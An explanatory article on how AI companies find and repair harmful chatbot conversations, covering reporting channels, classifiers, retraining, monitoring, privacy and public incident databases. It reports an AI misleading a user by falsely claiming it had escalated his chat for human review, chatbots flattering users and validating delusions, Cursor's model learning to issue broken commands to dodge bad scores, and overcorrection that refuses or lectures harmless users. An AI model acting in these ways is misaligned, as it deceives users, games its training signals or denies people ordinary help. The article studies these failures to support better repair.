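# How AI companies use reports of harmful conversations to repair deployed chatbots

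## What happens between a harmful conversation and a changed model?

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude hold open-ended conversations with hundreds of millions of people, and a small share go wrong. A chatbot may agree with a user's delusion, help someone plan self-harm, or praise a decision that will end the user's job or marriage. A harmful-interaction incident is a conversation with a deployed AI system (one already in public use) that caused harm or could plausibly have done so. A repair is any change the company makes in response, whether to the model, the software around it or the rules.

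Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. OpenAI, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so 0.07% would be about 630,000 people. This figure is rough because the percentage is older than the user count and OpenAI warns that its estimate may change materially. It also includes everyone who showed possible signs, whether or not the chatbot harmed them.

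Most of the detailed public evidence about repairs concerns OpenAI, though Anthropic has also published a fair amount. A general account of how companies repair their chatbots is therefore largely about these two.

### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The model computes each reply from its weights and the text it receives, which includes the user's messages and the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation and can edit without retraining the model. According to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Claude's system prompt includes guidance on handling sensitive conversations.

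The model runs alongside other programs, including classifiers, which are separate models that label messages, for example as showing suicidal intent. On Claude.ai, one such classifier triggers a banner with helplines. Classifiers can also change how the chatbot responds. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware and then adds instructions to the system prompt during the conversation, or in a few cases stops the reply.

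A router decides which of several models will answer. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of safety routing (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a chat turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch, one message at a time, to a model better suited to them. At first those messages went to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By October, OpenAI planned to send many of them to the quicker GPT-5 Instant (*Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025).

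The remaining parts are written rules. Account rules set out what users may do, and a company enforces them with warnings and bans. A behaviour specification sets out how the model should behave; OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the document describes the model, not the whole product, and that it is partly a target for the model's behaviour. Adding a sentence to the specification does not by itself change the model's replies.

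Before retraining a model, a company needs to check whether the model caused the problem. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes caused the problems, each affecting different users at different times, while the model's weights stayed the same. The complaints were about poor work, not harm, but retraining the model in response would have changed the wrong part of the product.

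### How training shapes a reply

A model first learns from a vast body of general text, and post-training then shapes how it behaves towards users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt and the training system scores them, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

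The scores come from several reward signals. One might rate accuracy, another safety, another whether users like the answer. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their weighting shape the model's behaviour. In a simplified example, a chatbot could give either of two replies to a user with a false belief. Reply A gently disagrees, and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval. Reply B agrees, and scores 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval. If accuracy counts for 70% of the total and approval for 30%, A scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.48. With weights of 40% and 60%, B scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.54. Training can therefore produce a flattering model even if nobody intends it to. Real systems combine more signals, in ways that companies mostly don't disclose.

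A deployed chatbot usually does not learn from a conversation as it happens. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the normal cycle, in which the developer freezes the weights, tests the model and deploys it, then collects feedback and trains a new version separately. A user who corrects a chatbot may get a better answer within that chat because the correction becomes part of the text the model reads, but the weights stay the same for everyone. Memory features store notes outside the model and feed them back in as text, so they do not change the weights either. The "safety summaries" in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) similarly carry brief notes about earlier warning signs into later chats for a limited time.

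One exception is Cursor, which retrains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor still tests each version after training and before release. The paper also shows that a model learns whatever behavior its rewards favor, even if the company didn't intend it. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued a broken command, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Another exception is OpenAI's router, which the company trains continuously on signals such as users switching models, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*.

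### One report, followed through

In an invented example, a man spends three weeks talking to a chatbot about a local radio station. He believes that the order of the songs carries messages for him. In the first week, the chatbot treats this as a curiosity. By the third, it tells him that the pattern is too regular to be chance and that he is right to keep it from his family. His sister sees the chat on his laptop, photographs the last few screens and sends the photos to the company.

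Repairing a model in response to a report of a harmful conversation takes eight steps: detecting the problem, triaging it, reproducing it, deciding what the right reply was, choosing a repair, testing it, releasing it and monitoring the results. Companies divide this work differently. OpenAI lists five steps for its mental health repairs (define the problem, measure it, check the approach with outside experts, mitigate, keep measuring), but these apply to a whole class of conversations, and a single report has to go through earlier steps before that work begins.

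In this case, detection happens through the sister's email. The company could also have learned of the chat from a classifier, a thumbs-down, or a paid reader. Cox found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

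Triage means deciding how serious the report is and who should handle it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this step for threats of violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context and decide whether to act against the account, escalate the case or dismiss it. That procedure mainly identifies users who are dangerous or break the rules. The man with the radio is neither, so a reviewer who asked only whether he had violated a policy would close the case, even though the chatbot's replies were at fault. Anthropic's internal procedures for safety concerns raised by users or third parties include assessing how specific and imminent a risk of suicide is.

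A single report is also easy to mistake for noise. When infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers in August 2025, Anthropic found it hard to tell the first complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only as complaints became more frequent late that month, according to the company's report *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

Next, engineers try to reproduce the fault, and the sister's photographs will probably not be enough. A reply depends on everything earlier in the chat, which by the third week includes the chatbot's own agreement. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) observes that the AI often becomes part of the delusion, not merely the medium through which the person expresses it. A tester who types the man's last message into a fresh chat may get a sensible answer and conclude that nothing is wrong. Engineers need the full transcript, along with the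 model version, system prompt and memory notes from that day, and they need to run it repeatedly because the same input can produce different replies. They may not have access to any of these records. In the August 2025 case, Anthropic said that its own privacy controls had kept engineers from the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Before a harmful reply can be repaired, someone has to decide what the chatbot should have said. If a user expresses a delusional belief, agreeing reinforces it, but flatly contradicting it might end the conversation. OpenAI writes guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe desired and undesired replies to sensitive messages. In one published example, a user thinks that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The desired reply acknowledges his fear, says plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers exercises to calm the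 panic and suggests people he could talk to. Experts do not always agree on which replies are desirable. OpenAI found that clinicians reached the same verdict 71–77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose between two verdicts at random. The behaviour specification settles some questions in advance. Where it lacks a rule or is vague, the company has to write the rule first, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it made explicit that its models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress.

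### Choosing a repair

The company now has six main options for repairing the model, but there are few published figures on how long they take. In April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, it edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Retraining is slower. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) compares an update dated 3 October 2025, which responds better to distress, with the version of 15 August. The two versions are seven weeks apart, but work on the update had begun before the August version came out.

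| Repair | What it changes | Typical speed | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | The instructions the model reads before every chat | Hours to days | The model may follow the instruction unevenly, and its underlying tendency remains |
| Classifier | Which messages trigger a banner, a block, a reroute or human review | Quick for a new threshold; slower for a new classifier, which needs labelled examples | Misses and false alarms |
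| Routing | Which model answers a given message | Immediate within a chat, once the router exists | Helps only if the router spots the message and the second model handles it better |
| Rule change | The behaviour specification, or what users may do | A ban works at once; OpenAI writes its specification up to about three months ahead of the model | New wording leaves the weights alone, and a ban does not correct a bad reply |
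| Retraining | The weights | Weeks to months | Can shift behaviour that nobody meant to change |
| Rollback | The whole model or prompt, which an earlier version replaces | About a day | Loses the update's improvements and brings back the older version's faults |

In the radio case, a rollback makes sense only if an earlier version handled such chats better. A sensible company would probably combine repairs: a line in the system prompt this week, routing for messages that suggest psychosis, and new training examples for the next version. Whether the man's own chat can be used as an example depends partly on his settings. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) reports that turning off ChatGPT's "Improve" setting keeps new chats out of training but does not apply to earlier ones.

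### Testing, release and monitoring

The most direct test is to replay the bad conversation to the repaired model. Anthropic does this with real chats that users sent through its feedback button. The new model treats the old replies as its own and has to continue from there, which is harder than starting fresh because models tend to stay consistent with what they already wrote. On chats about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. On a broad set of older chats that tested for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference to Haiku's training, which emphasised pushback, sometimes to a degree that users could find excessive.

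A repaired model also has to pass the ordinary tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations, has staff try the model by hand, checks its safety and then gives it to a small number of users to compare with the current version. A company can also keep the radio conversation as a regression test and rerun it on every later version to see whether the failure has come back. Tests of harmless conversations matter just as much, because the listener who asks why a station repeats its songs gets the same new weights as the man who hears messages in them. When OpenAI tested its safety summaries, it also checked everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries.

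After release, the company monitors real conversations, known as production traffic. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its mental health guidelines had become 65% rarer in production traffic. On a challenge set, a collection of deliberately difficult test conversations that models tend to fail, automated grading rated 92% of replies acceptable, up from 27%. Because the set is so hard, its error rate is a poor guide to typical chats. The production estimate depends on finding the relevant conversations, and only about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector for something so rare has to trade precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, against recall, the share of real cases that it flags. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to get useful recall.

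Anthropic has described nearly every step from harmful conversations to a changed model in one case, though that case began with a sample of traffic rather than a complaint. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports sycophancy in 25% of conversations that sought relationship advice. It was more common when users pushed back. The researchers turned the patterns of pushback into invented training scenarios, had another copy of Claude grade the answers, and replayed real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. The researchers do not attribute the whole drop to the new scenarios, because many other things had also changed between the two models.

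### Three ways to fail

Delay is the time between when a company learns of a fault, or could have learned of it, and when the chatbot's behavior changes. For the man with the radio, it starts well before his sister writes if a classifier could have caught the chat in its first week. Overcorrection is a repair that makes the chatbot refuse or deflect harmless requests, or lecture the people who make them. The chatbot would then suggest that the listener with a question about repeated songs see a doctor. A narrow fix is a repair that stops the reported case but leaves close variants or the underlying cause in place. After a narrow fix, the chatbot would firmly deny that songs carry secret messages, but a week later agree with someone else that number plates do.

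## How do companies find out that a conversation went wrong?

Companies learn about harmful conversations from users' complaints, from their own monitoring, and from outsiders such as researchers and reporters. In the radio example, the company heard about the chat only because the man's sister happened to see his laptop. He was enjoying the chat, so he had no reason to complain.

| Channel | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
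|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down rating | Replies that annoy users or are plainly wrong | Harm that the user enjoys or doesn't notice |
| In-product report | Content that breaks the company's rules | Bad replies to users who broke no rule |
| Support email | Detailed accounts from people who have recognised the harm | Users who still believe the chatbot |
| Automated scanning | Problems the company has decided to look for | New kinds of failure, and harm that builds slowly |
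| Human reviewers | Context that a classifier misreads | Nearly all chats, because people can read so few |
| Outside researchers | Faults that show up in repeated tests or across many users | Most of what happens in private chats |
| The press | Severe cases in which the user or family will talk | Milder harm, and people who stay silent |
| Lawsuits | The gravest cases, often with transcripts | Harm that nobody sues over |

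### Complaints from users

Giving a thumbs-down takes a second, so companies can collect many of them. But a thumbs-down gives little information about what was wrong, and it measures whether the user liked the reply, which is a poor guide to harm. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users in an April 2025 trial preferred one version of GPT-4o and were more likely to come back to it daily. That version looked successful if judged only by ratings and return visits, but OpenAI soon withdrew it for flattering people.

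Some of the people at greatest risk are the most attached to the chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, had written to ChatGPT, "You're my only friend, to be honest," according to transcripts his family gave to PolitiFact. A user who feels this way is unlikely to file a complaint. Relatives can't always file one for them, because they may not know about the user's distress. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns a woman who told only ChatGPT about her distress before she died.

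Even a user who feels ill may be unable to report the cause. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by The Observer, describes Jim, an English sign-maker who had a psychotic episode in spring 2025 after weeks of long conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok. Jim suspected the chatbot but couldn't make himself understood. His family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still, and his doctors took months to connect his illness to the chatbot. Months after he left hospital, he learned from a news article that other people had had similar experiences.

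Users who do complain may find that the form is meant for reporting rule violations. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI invites reports of content that may break the law or its terms. The responses it lists, which include warnings, account restrictions and limits on sharing, all act on users or their content and don't change how the model replies.

Users can give a fuller account in a support email, but companies receive a huge number of these emails. OpenAI uses classifiers to sort millions of support tickets into product areas and themes, and GPT-5 to summarise them. This helps the company notice problems that thousands of people share. A single grave report, however, adds only one to a category's count, and if the software or a support agent misreads it, it may be counted in the wrong category.

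### The Allan Brooks case

The best-documented failure of these channels is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on him. It urged him to warn the US National Security Agency about flaws in internet security. The conversation was more than a million words long and took about 300 hours. Brooks stopped believing these claims after about three weeks, with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*.

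Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, partly as a safety researcher, then read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks tried to report the problem by telling ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, it said that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had raised another one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and ChatGPT told him that the chat was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

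All of this was false. ChatGPT could not request a human review or check whether OpenAI's automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler found the replies so convincing that he checked with OpenAI in case the company had added the feature since he left. A false assurance like this can keep a company from getting a real report, because a user who believes it has no reason to send one. Brooks didn't believe it and wrote to OpenAI's support team.

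Brooks told OpenAI that the experience had "a severe psychological impact" on him, described what ChatGPT had encouraged him to do, and offered the full transcripts, which engineers need to reproduce a fault. He received an automated screening message, then a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and manage its stored memories. Brooks answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply explained in general terms why chatbots make mistakes and advised him to give bad responses a thumbs-down, which records only dislike. He wrote again and attached files of excerpts, but according to Adler, OpenAI still did not engage with the details.

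OpenAI also had tools that could have found the conversation without Brooks's help. In March 2025 it had published classifiers, developed with the MIT Media Lab, for studying users' emotional well-being. Adler ran some of them on the transcripts. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his "uniqueness" (Landymore, *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*). *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that the percentages come from one sample of 200 messages and that OpenAI had never committed to using the classifiers in practice.

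Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. The percentages are strong evidence that something was wrong in this conversation. They don't by themselves show that the classifiers would have picked it out from hundreds of millions of others, because that depends on how often the classifiers also flag harmless chats, such as one in which a user is right and ChatGPT keeps agreeing.

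### Why most flags can be false alarms

Automated scanning finds only what a company has chosen to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but weren't yet searching chats for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company has since begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. Flagging a message also does little good unless the company acts on it. The Raine family's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm without intervening, as reported in Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*.

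When a problem is rare, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. At OpenAI's estimate of 0.01%, 100 in every million ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a classifier has 99% recall, so it catches 99 of those 100. Suppose it also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other messages. There are 999,900 of these, so it produces about 1,000 false flags. Precision is then:

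true flags ÷ all flags = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

The error rates are invented, but OpenAI describes the same difficulty. It compares detecting harmful conversations to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A human reviewer checking these flags would read about eleven messages to find one real case. That may be acceptable if the reviewer has time and the cases are serious, but it also means that a stranger reads messages from ten people who showed no such signs. After many false alarms, a tired reviewer might also dismiss a real case.

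A stricter classifier threshold would reduce false alarms, but it usually misses more real cases. If the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01% and recall stayed at 99%, precision would rise to about 50%. If recall fell to 70% at that same false-alarm rate, the company would miss 30 of the 100 messages, and precision would be about 41%.

A company could instead judge each user's whole week of messages. By OpenAI's estimates, real cases are seven times as common among weekly users (0.07%) as among messages. With the original error rates, a million users would produce 693 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so 41% of the flags would be correct. But those error rates are harder to achieve for a whole week. If the company flagged anyone with at least one flagged message, a person who sent 50 harmless messages would have about a 5% chance of a false flag, assuming the errors were independent.

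The precision a company needs depends on what it does with a flag. A banner with a helpline number barely inconveniences a healthy user, so a company can show it on weak evidence. Banning an account or calling the police on the same evidence would be reckless. Even a correct flag identifies only a person who may be unwell. The chatbot may have answered that person well, so the company must also check its replies to find harmful interactions, as the classifiers in the Brooks case did.

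False alarms can also distort estimates of how common the problem is. If a company used the classifier in the example and counted its flags, it would conclude that 0.11% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania, eleven times the true share. OpenAI presumably corrects for this, but outsiders can't check how. Georgetown Law criticises the company for not describing its method in detail. A member of OpenAI's expert council on well-being told The Observer that the council doesn't know how the company arrived at its figures, according to Pulitzer Center.

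### Who reads the flagged chats

Little is publicly known about how many people at OpenAI review flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, says only that "a small team" handles threats to other people. The company may refer an imminent threat to the police, but at the time it did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the millions of messages it has to go through.

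A larger team would not solve the problem. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. Michigan Public calculates that, with 900 million users, this is about 1.35 million people a week. Even if a classifier found all of them with no false alarms, spending ten minutes on each would take reviewers 225,000 hours a week, or more than 5,600 people working full time. OpenAI therefore has to leave most of these conversations to the model and its automatic safeguards, and have people review only a small fraction.

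The contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies can notice a flattering or careless answer that no classifier was built to find. But according to Cox, they don't see usernames, so a contractor who came across someone in danger wouldn't know who it was. Google also relies on human raters. A Guardian investigation, discussed in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, describes thousands of people who help train Google's AI, including a technical writer from Texas who rated and moderated its output.

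### Finding patterns without reading each chat

Since people can read so few chats, companies also use models to summarise large numbers of them. Anthropic introduced a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. Claude writes a short summary of each conversation that leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that contain too few people, so that an analyst sees a pattern without seeing anyone's conversation.

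Unlike an ordinary classifier, Clio can reveal a kind of use that nobody had thought to look for. However, the way it protects users can also hide harmful conversations. An unusual delusion that affects one person may never form a group large enough for an analyst to see, and a summary that records only "user discusses mathematics" would omit what mattered about a conversation like Brooks's.

OpenAI has tested a method that looks more directly for the chatbot's mistakes. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models, called "AI judges", search past conversations for signs that a user's mood got worse, then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change. Other steps group the problems into themes. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

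Users apparently hadn't noticed some of the failures, but others had made them angry. In one chat, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to do work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited for hours before it said that it couldn't do the work. The chatbot in the Brooks case similarly claimed an ability it didn't have when it said it had reported the conversation to OpenAI. A company that finds this pattern in ordinary chats can fix it before the chatbot misleads someone in a crisis.

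More capable judges did better in tests. GPT-5 was better than the older models o3 and o1 at finding real problems without raising false alarms, and its severity ratings were closer to those of human experts. But the test set contained a larger share of bad behaviour than real traffic does, so precision in everyday use would probably be lower.

The method may also miss cases where a company most needs help. It can detect a user whose mood gets worse, but someone who is thrilled to believe he has saved the world may show no such decline until the delusion collapses. To find him earlier, a company has to look at what the chatbot is affirming, however happy the user seems. The method is also less private than Clio because the judges quote the conversation as evidence, which lets staff check a diagnosis but exposes the user's words.

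### Researchers, reporters and lawsuits

Outside researchers can find effects that no single complaint would reveal. In a joint study, OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month and analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use didn't necessarily cause these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use the chatbot more. But the study gave OpenAI a group to monitor that it would have counted as satisfied customers if it had relied on ratings.

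Researchers can also test chatbots with simulated users. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models in a conversation that became steadily more delusional. xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely, according to Pulitzer Center. Google said it couldn't fully assess the findings because it hadn't seen the prompt or the conversations. It has since updated Gemini, and Nicholls says the newer version appears safer. If the researcher shares the transcripts, a company can reproduce a test like this more easily than a user's complaint, but such tests can't show how often real users have these conversations.

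Researchers have often depended on journalists for real cases. A team led by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, drew its 17 cases of chatbot-related psychosis from news articles published between April and June 2025, as Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports. By November 2025, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Users had also written to OpenAI directly, including in a wave of strange emails to its executives in March 2025. Reporters could read the transcripts and interview the people involved, which the support team had not done for Brooks. But they see mostly dramatic cases, so their count can't show how common the problem is. Public incident databases have the same bias because they draw heavily on news coverage.

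Lawsuits come later still. Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued in August. Lawsuits add evidence, because a family can submit a transcript and a court can order a company to produce its records. But each side has an interest in how the conversation is presented. OpenAI argued that the Raine complaint quoted selected parts of his conversations that needed more context.

### The privacy cost

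Almost every improvement in detection requires a person or a program to examine more of users' private conversations. People tell chatbots things that they tell nobody else, and many don't realise that a person may read what they write. Someone who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

OpenAI uses a program to remove personal information before contractors see a chat, but it acknowledges that the program can miss unusual identifiers. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes shows where the person lives and what they have used ChatGPT for. Removing a name may not make a user anonymous if their memories contain such details. *ChatGPT knows everything about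 its users* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes a study which found that 28% of the ChatGPT memories it examined contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user.

The companies give users different choices about human review. Anthropic told 404 Media that people review chats to improve its models only if the user has turned that setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users about human review, but it pointed to a help page after the article came out. Constantin argues that inadequate disclosure could be a legal problem in Europe. In September 2025, in a case that did not concern OpenAI, the EU's highest court held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, even if the eventual recipient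 can't identify them.

OpenAI's AI judges examine only chats from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. This protects users who opt out, but it also means the method will miss any harmful conversations they have. Separately, OpenAI says it monitors activity for violations using automated systems and human review, and it doesn't mention an opt-out when describing that monitoring.

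How long a company keeps chats also matters, because reports can arrive months after the conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for up to five years if users let it train on them, and for 30 days after deletion otherwise. Google's 2025 terms for Gemini allowed it to keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted their history. OpenAI's policy that year was to remove deleted chats within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them. Someone like Jim, who took months to understand what had happened to him, could have lost the best evidence of what went wrong if the chats had been deleted in the meantime.

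## What do public incident records add?

News stories and lawsuits about chatbots also feed searchable public databases of AI incidents. The idea comes from aviation, where investigators publish what went wrong so that other airlines can avoid it. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had built a shared record of them. He began work on the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which he helped found, now runs it.

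People submit news articles, court filings or social media posts to the AIID, and editors decide whether they qualify. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), a submission qualifies if it describes a specific event that harmed or nearly harmed someone and probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI system involved. Editors attach later articles about the event to the same entry.

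The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. A model also writes each entry's summary and fills in the other fields.

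AIAAIC, an independent repository, covers controversies as well as incidents. Anyone can submit a report through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check the submissions. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's entries by type of risk, rather than collecting incidents itself.

| Database | Who runs it | How an entry gets in | Main fields | Size |
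|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | People submit public sources, and editors review them | Title, date, short description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems involved, source reports | Entry numbers had reached at least 1783 by late 2026 |
| AIM | OECD | Software collects news, and language models classify it | Summary, country, industry, harm type, severity, people affected | About 19,500 incidents and hazards in December 2026 |
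| AIAAIC | An independent initiative | People submit cases, and reviewers check them | Include a description, date and country | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Researchers at MIT | A model classifies AIID entries | Risk type, cause, intent, timing | Follows the AIID |

These totals are hard to compare. The AIAAIC count, from *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), is two years old. The total from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) is by far the largest, but it includes many warnings about things that haven't happened. For example, a hazard listed on 1 December 2026 was a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that advanced AI could make asset prices collapse.

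Because a false or offensive chatbot reply isn't enough for inclusion in the AIID, editors look for signs that someone relied on it, suffered psychological injury or had repeated harmful exchanges. They usually leave out cases in which a built-in safeguard stopped the harm, so an engineer can't use the database to learn which safeguards work. The case of the man who heard messages in radio playlists might qualify, but only if his sister or someone else made it public.

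### What an engineer can get from one entry

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) concerns Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI. Its one-paragraph description lists allegations that ChatGPT gave him details of suicide methods, validated his attempts and at times discouraged him from telling his family. An editor's note adds that Raine reportedly began using GPT-4o in late 2024, was discussing suicidal thoughts with it by January 2025, made attempts in March and died on 11 April. The entry links to eight reports, most of them news articles.

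An engineer at any company could turn these allegations into tests. For example, a simulated teenager could say he is thinking of talking to his mother, and the tester could check whether the chatbot encourages him to do it. The timeline suggests such a test should cover a long relationship with the chatbot.

But the engineer could not reproduce the original failure, because the entry has no transcript, system prompt, memory notes or account settings. It names GPT-4o without giving a version, and Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name. No field records whether OpenAI repaired the fault. The page is labelled "Responded", but the response is a post about how OpenAI approaches mental health lawsuits. Under the AIID's own rules, a response should be a concrete action taken because of the incident, such as an investigation or an update to the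 model.

Finding similar cases is also difficult. An editor has linked Raine's entry to one about a 23-year-old ChatGPT user in Texas who died by suicide. But the page's automatic suggestions, which rely on similar wording, are entries about a mistaken licence-plate alert, a security robot that ran over a child in a shopping centre and a worker fired by a computer program. The MIT classification, "overreliance and unsafe use", is too broad to pick out chatbots that discourage people from seeking help.

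AIM has at least two entries for Raine's death. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) covers the lawsuit. Eight months later, the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) covers his mother's campaign for new laws. AIM collects articles about an event for only four days, so later coverage can become a separate entry. The second entry's summary presents the family's allegations as fact.

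### Harms that the press doesn't cover

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to measure how much the databases miss. They looked for conversations in which a US user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but only six of the twelve were about individual people, and the rest were safety tests and broader reports. AIM had 85 matches over the two years, but only four cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles.

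They then estimated the true number of such conversations at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all US chatbot users and multiplied the result by the rate of bad replies in OpenAI's tests. The estimate is probably too high, because those tests used deliberately difficult conversations. But even if it is a hundred times too high, there were 40,000 such conversations in 2025, compared with six AIID entries about individuals.

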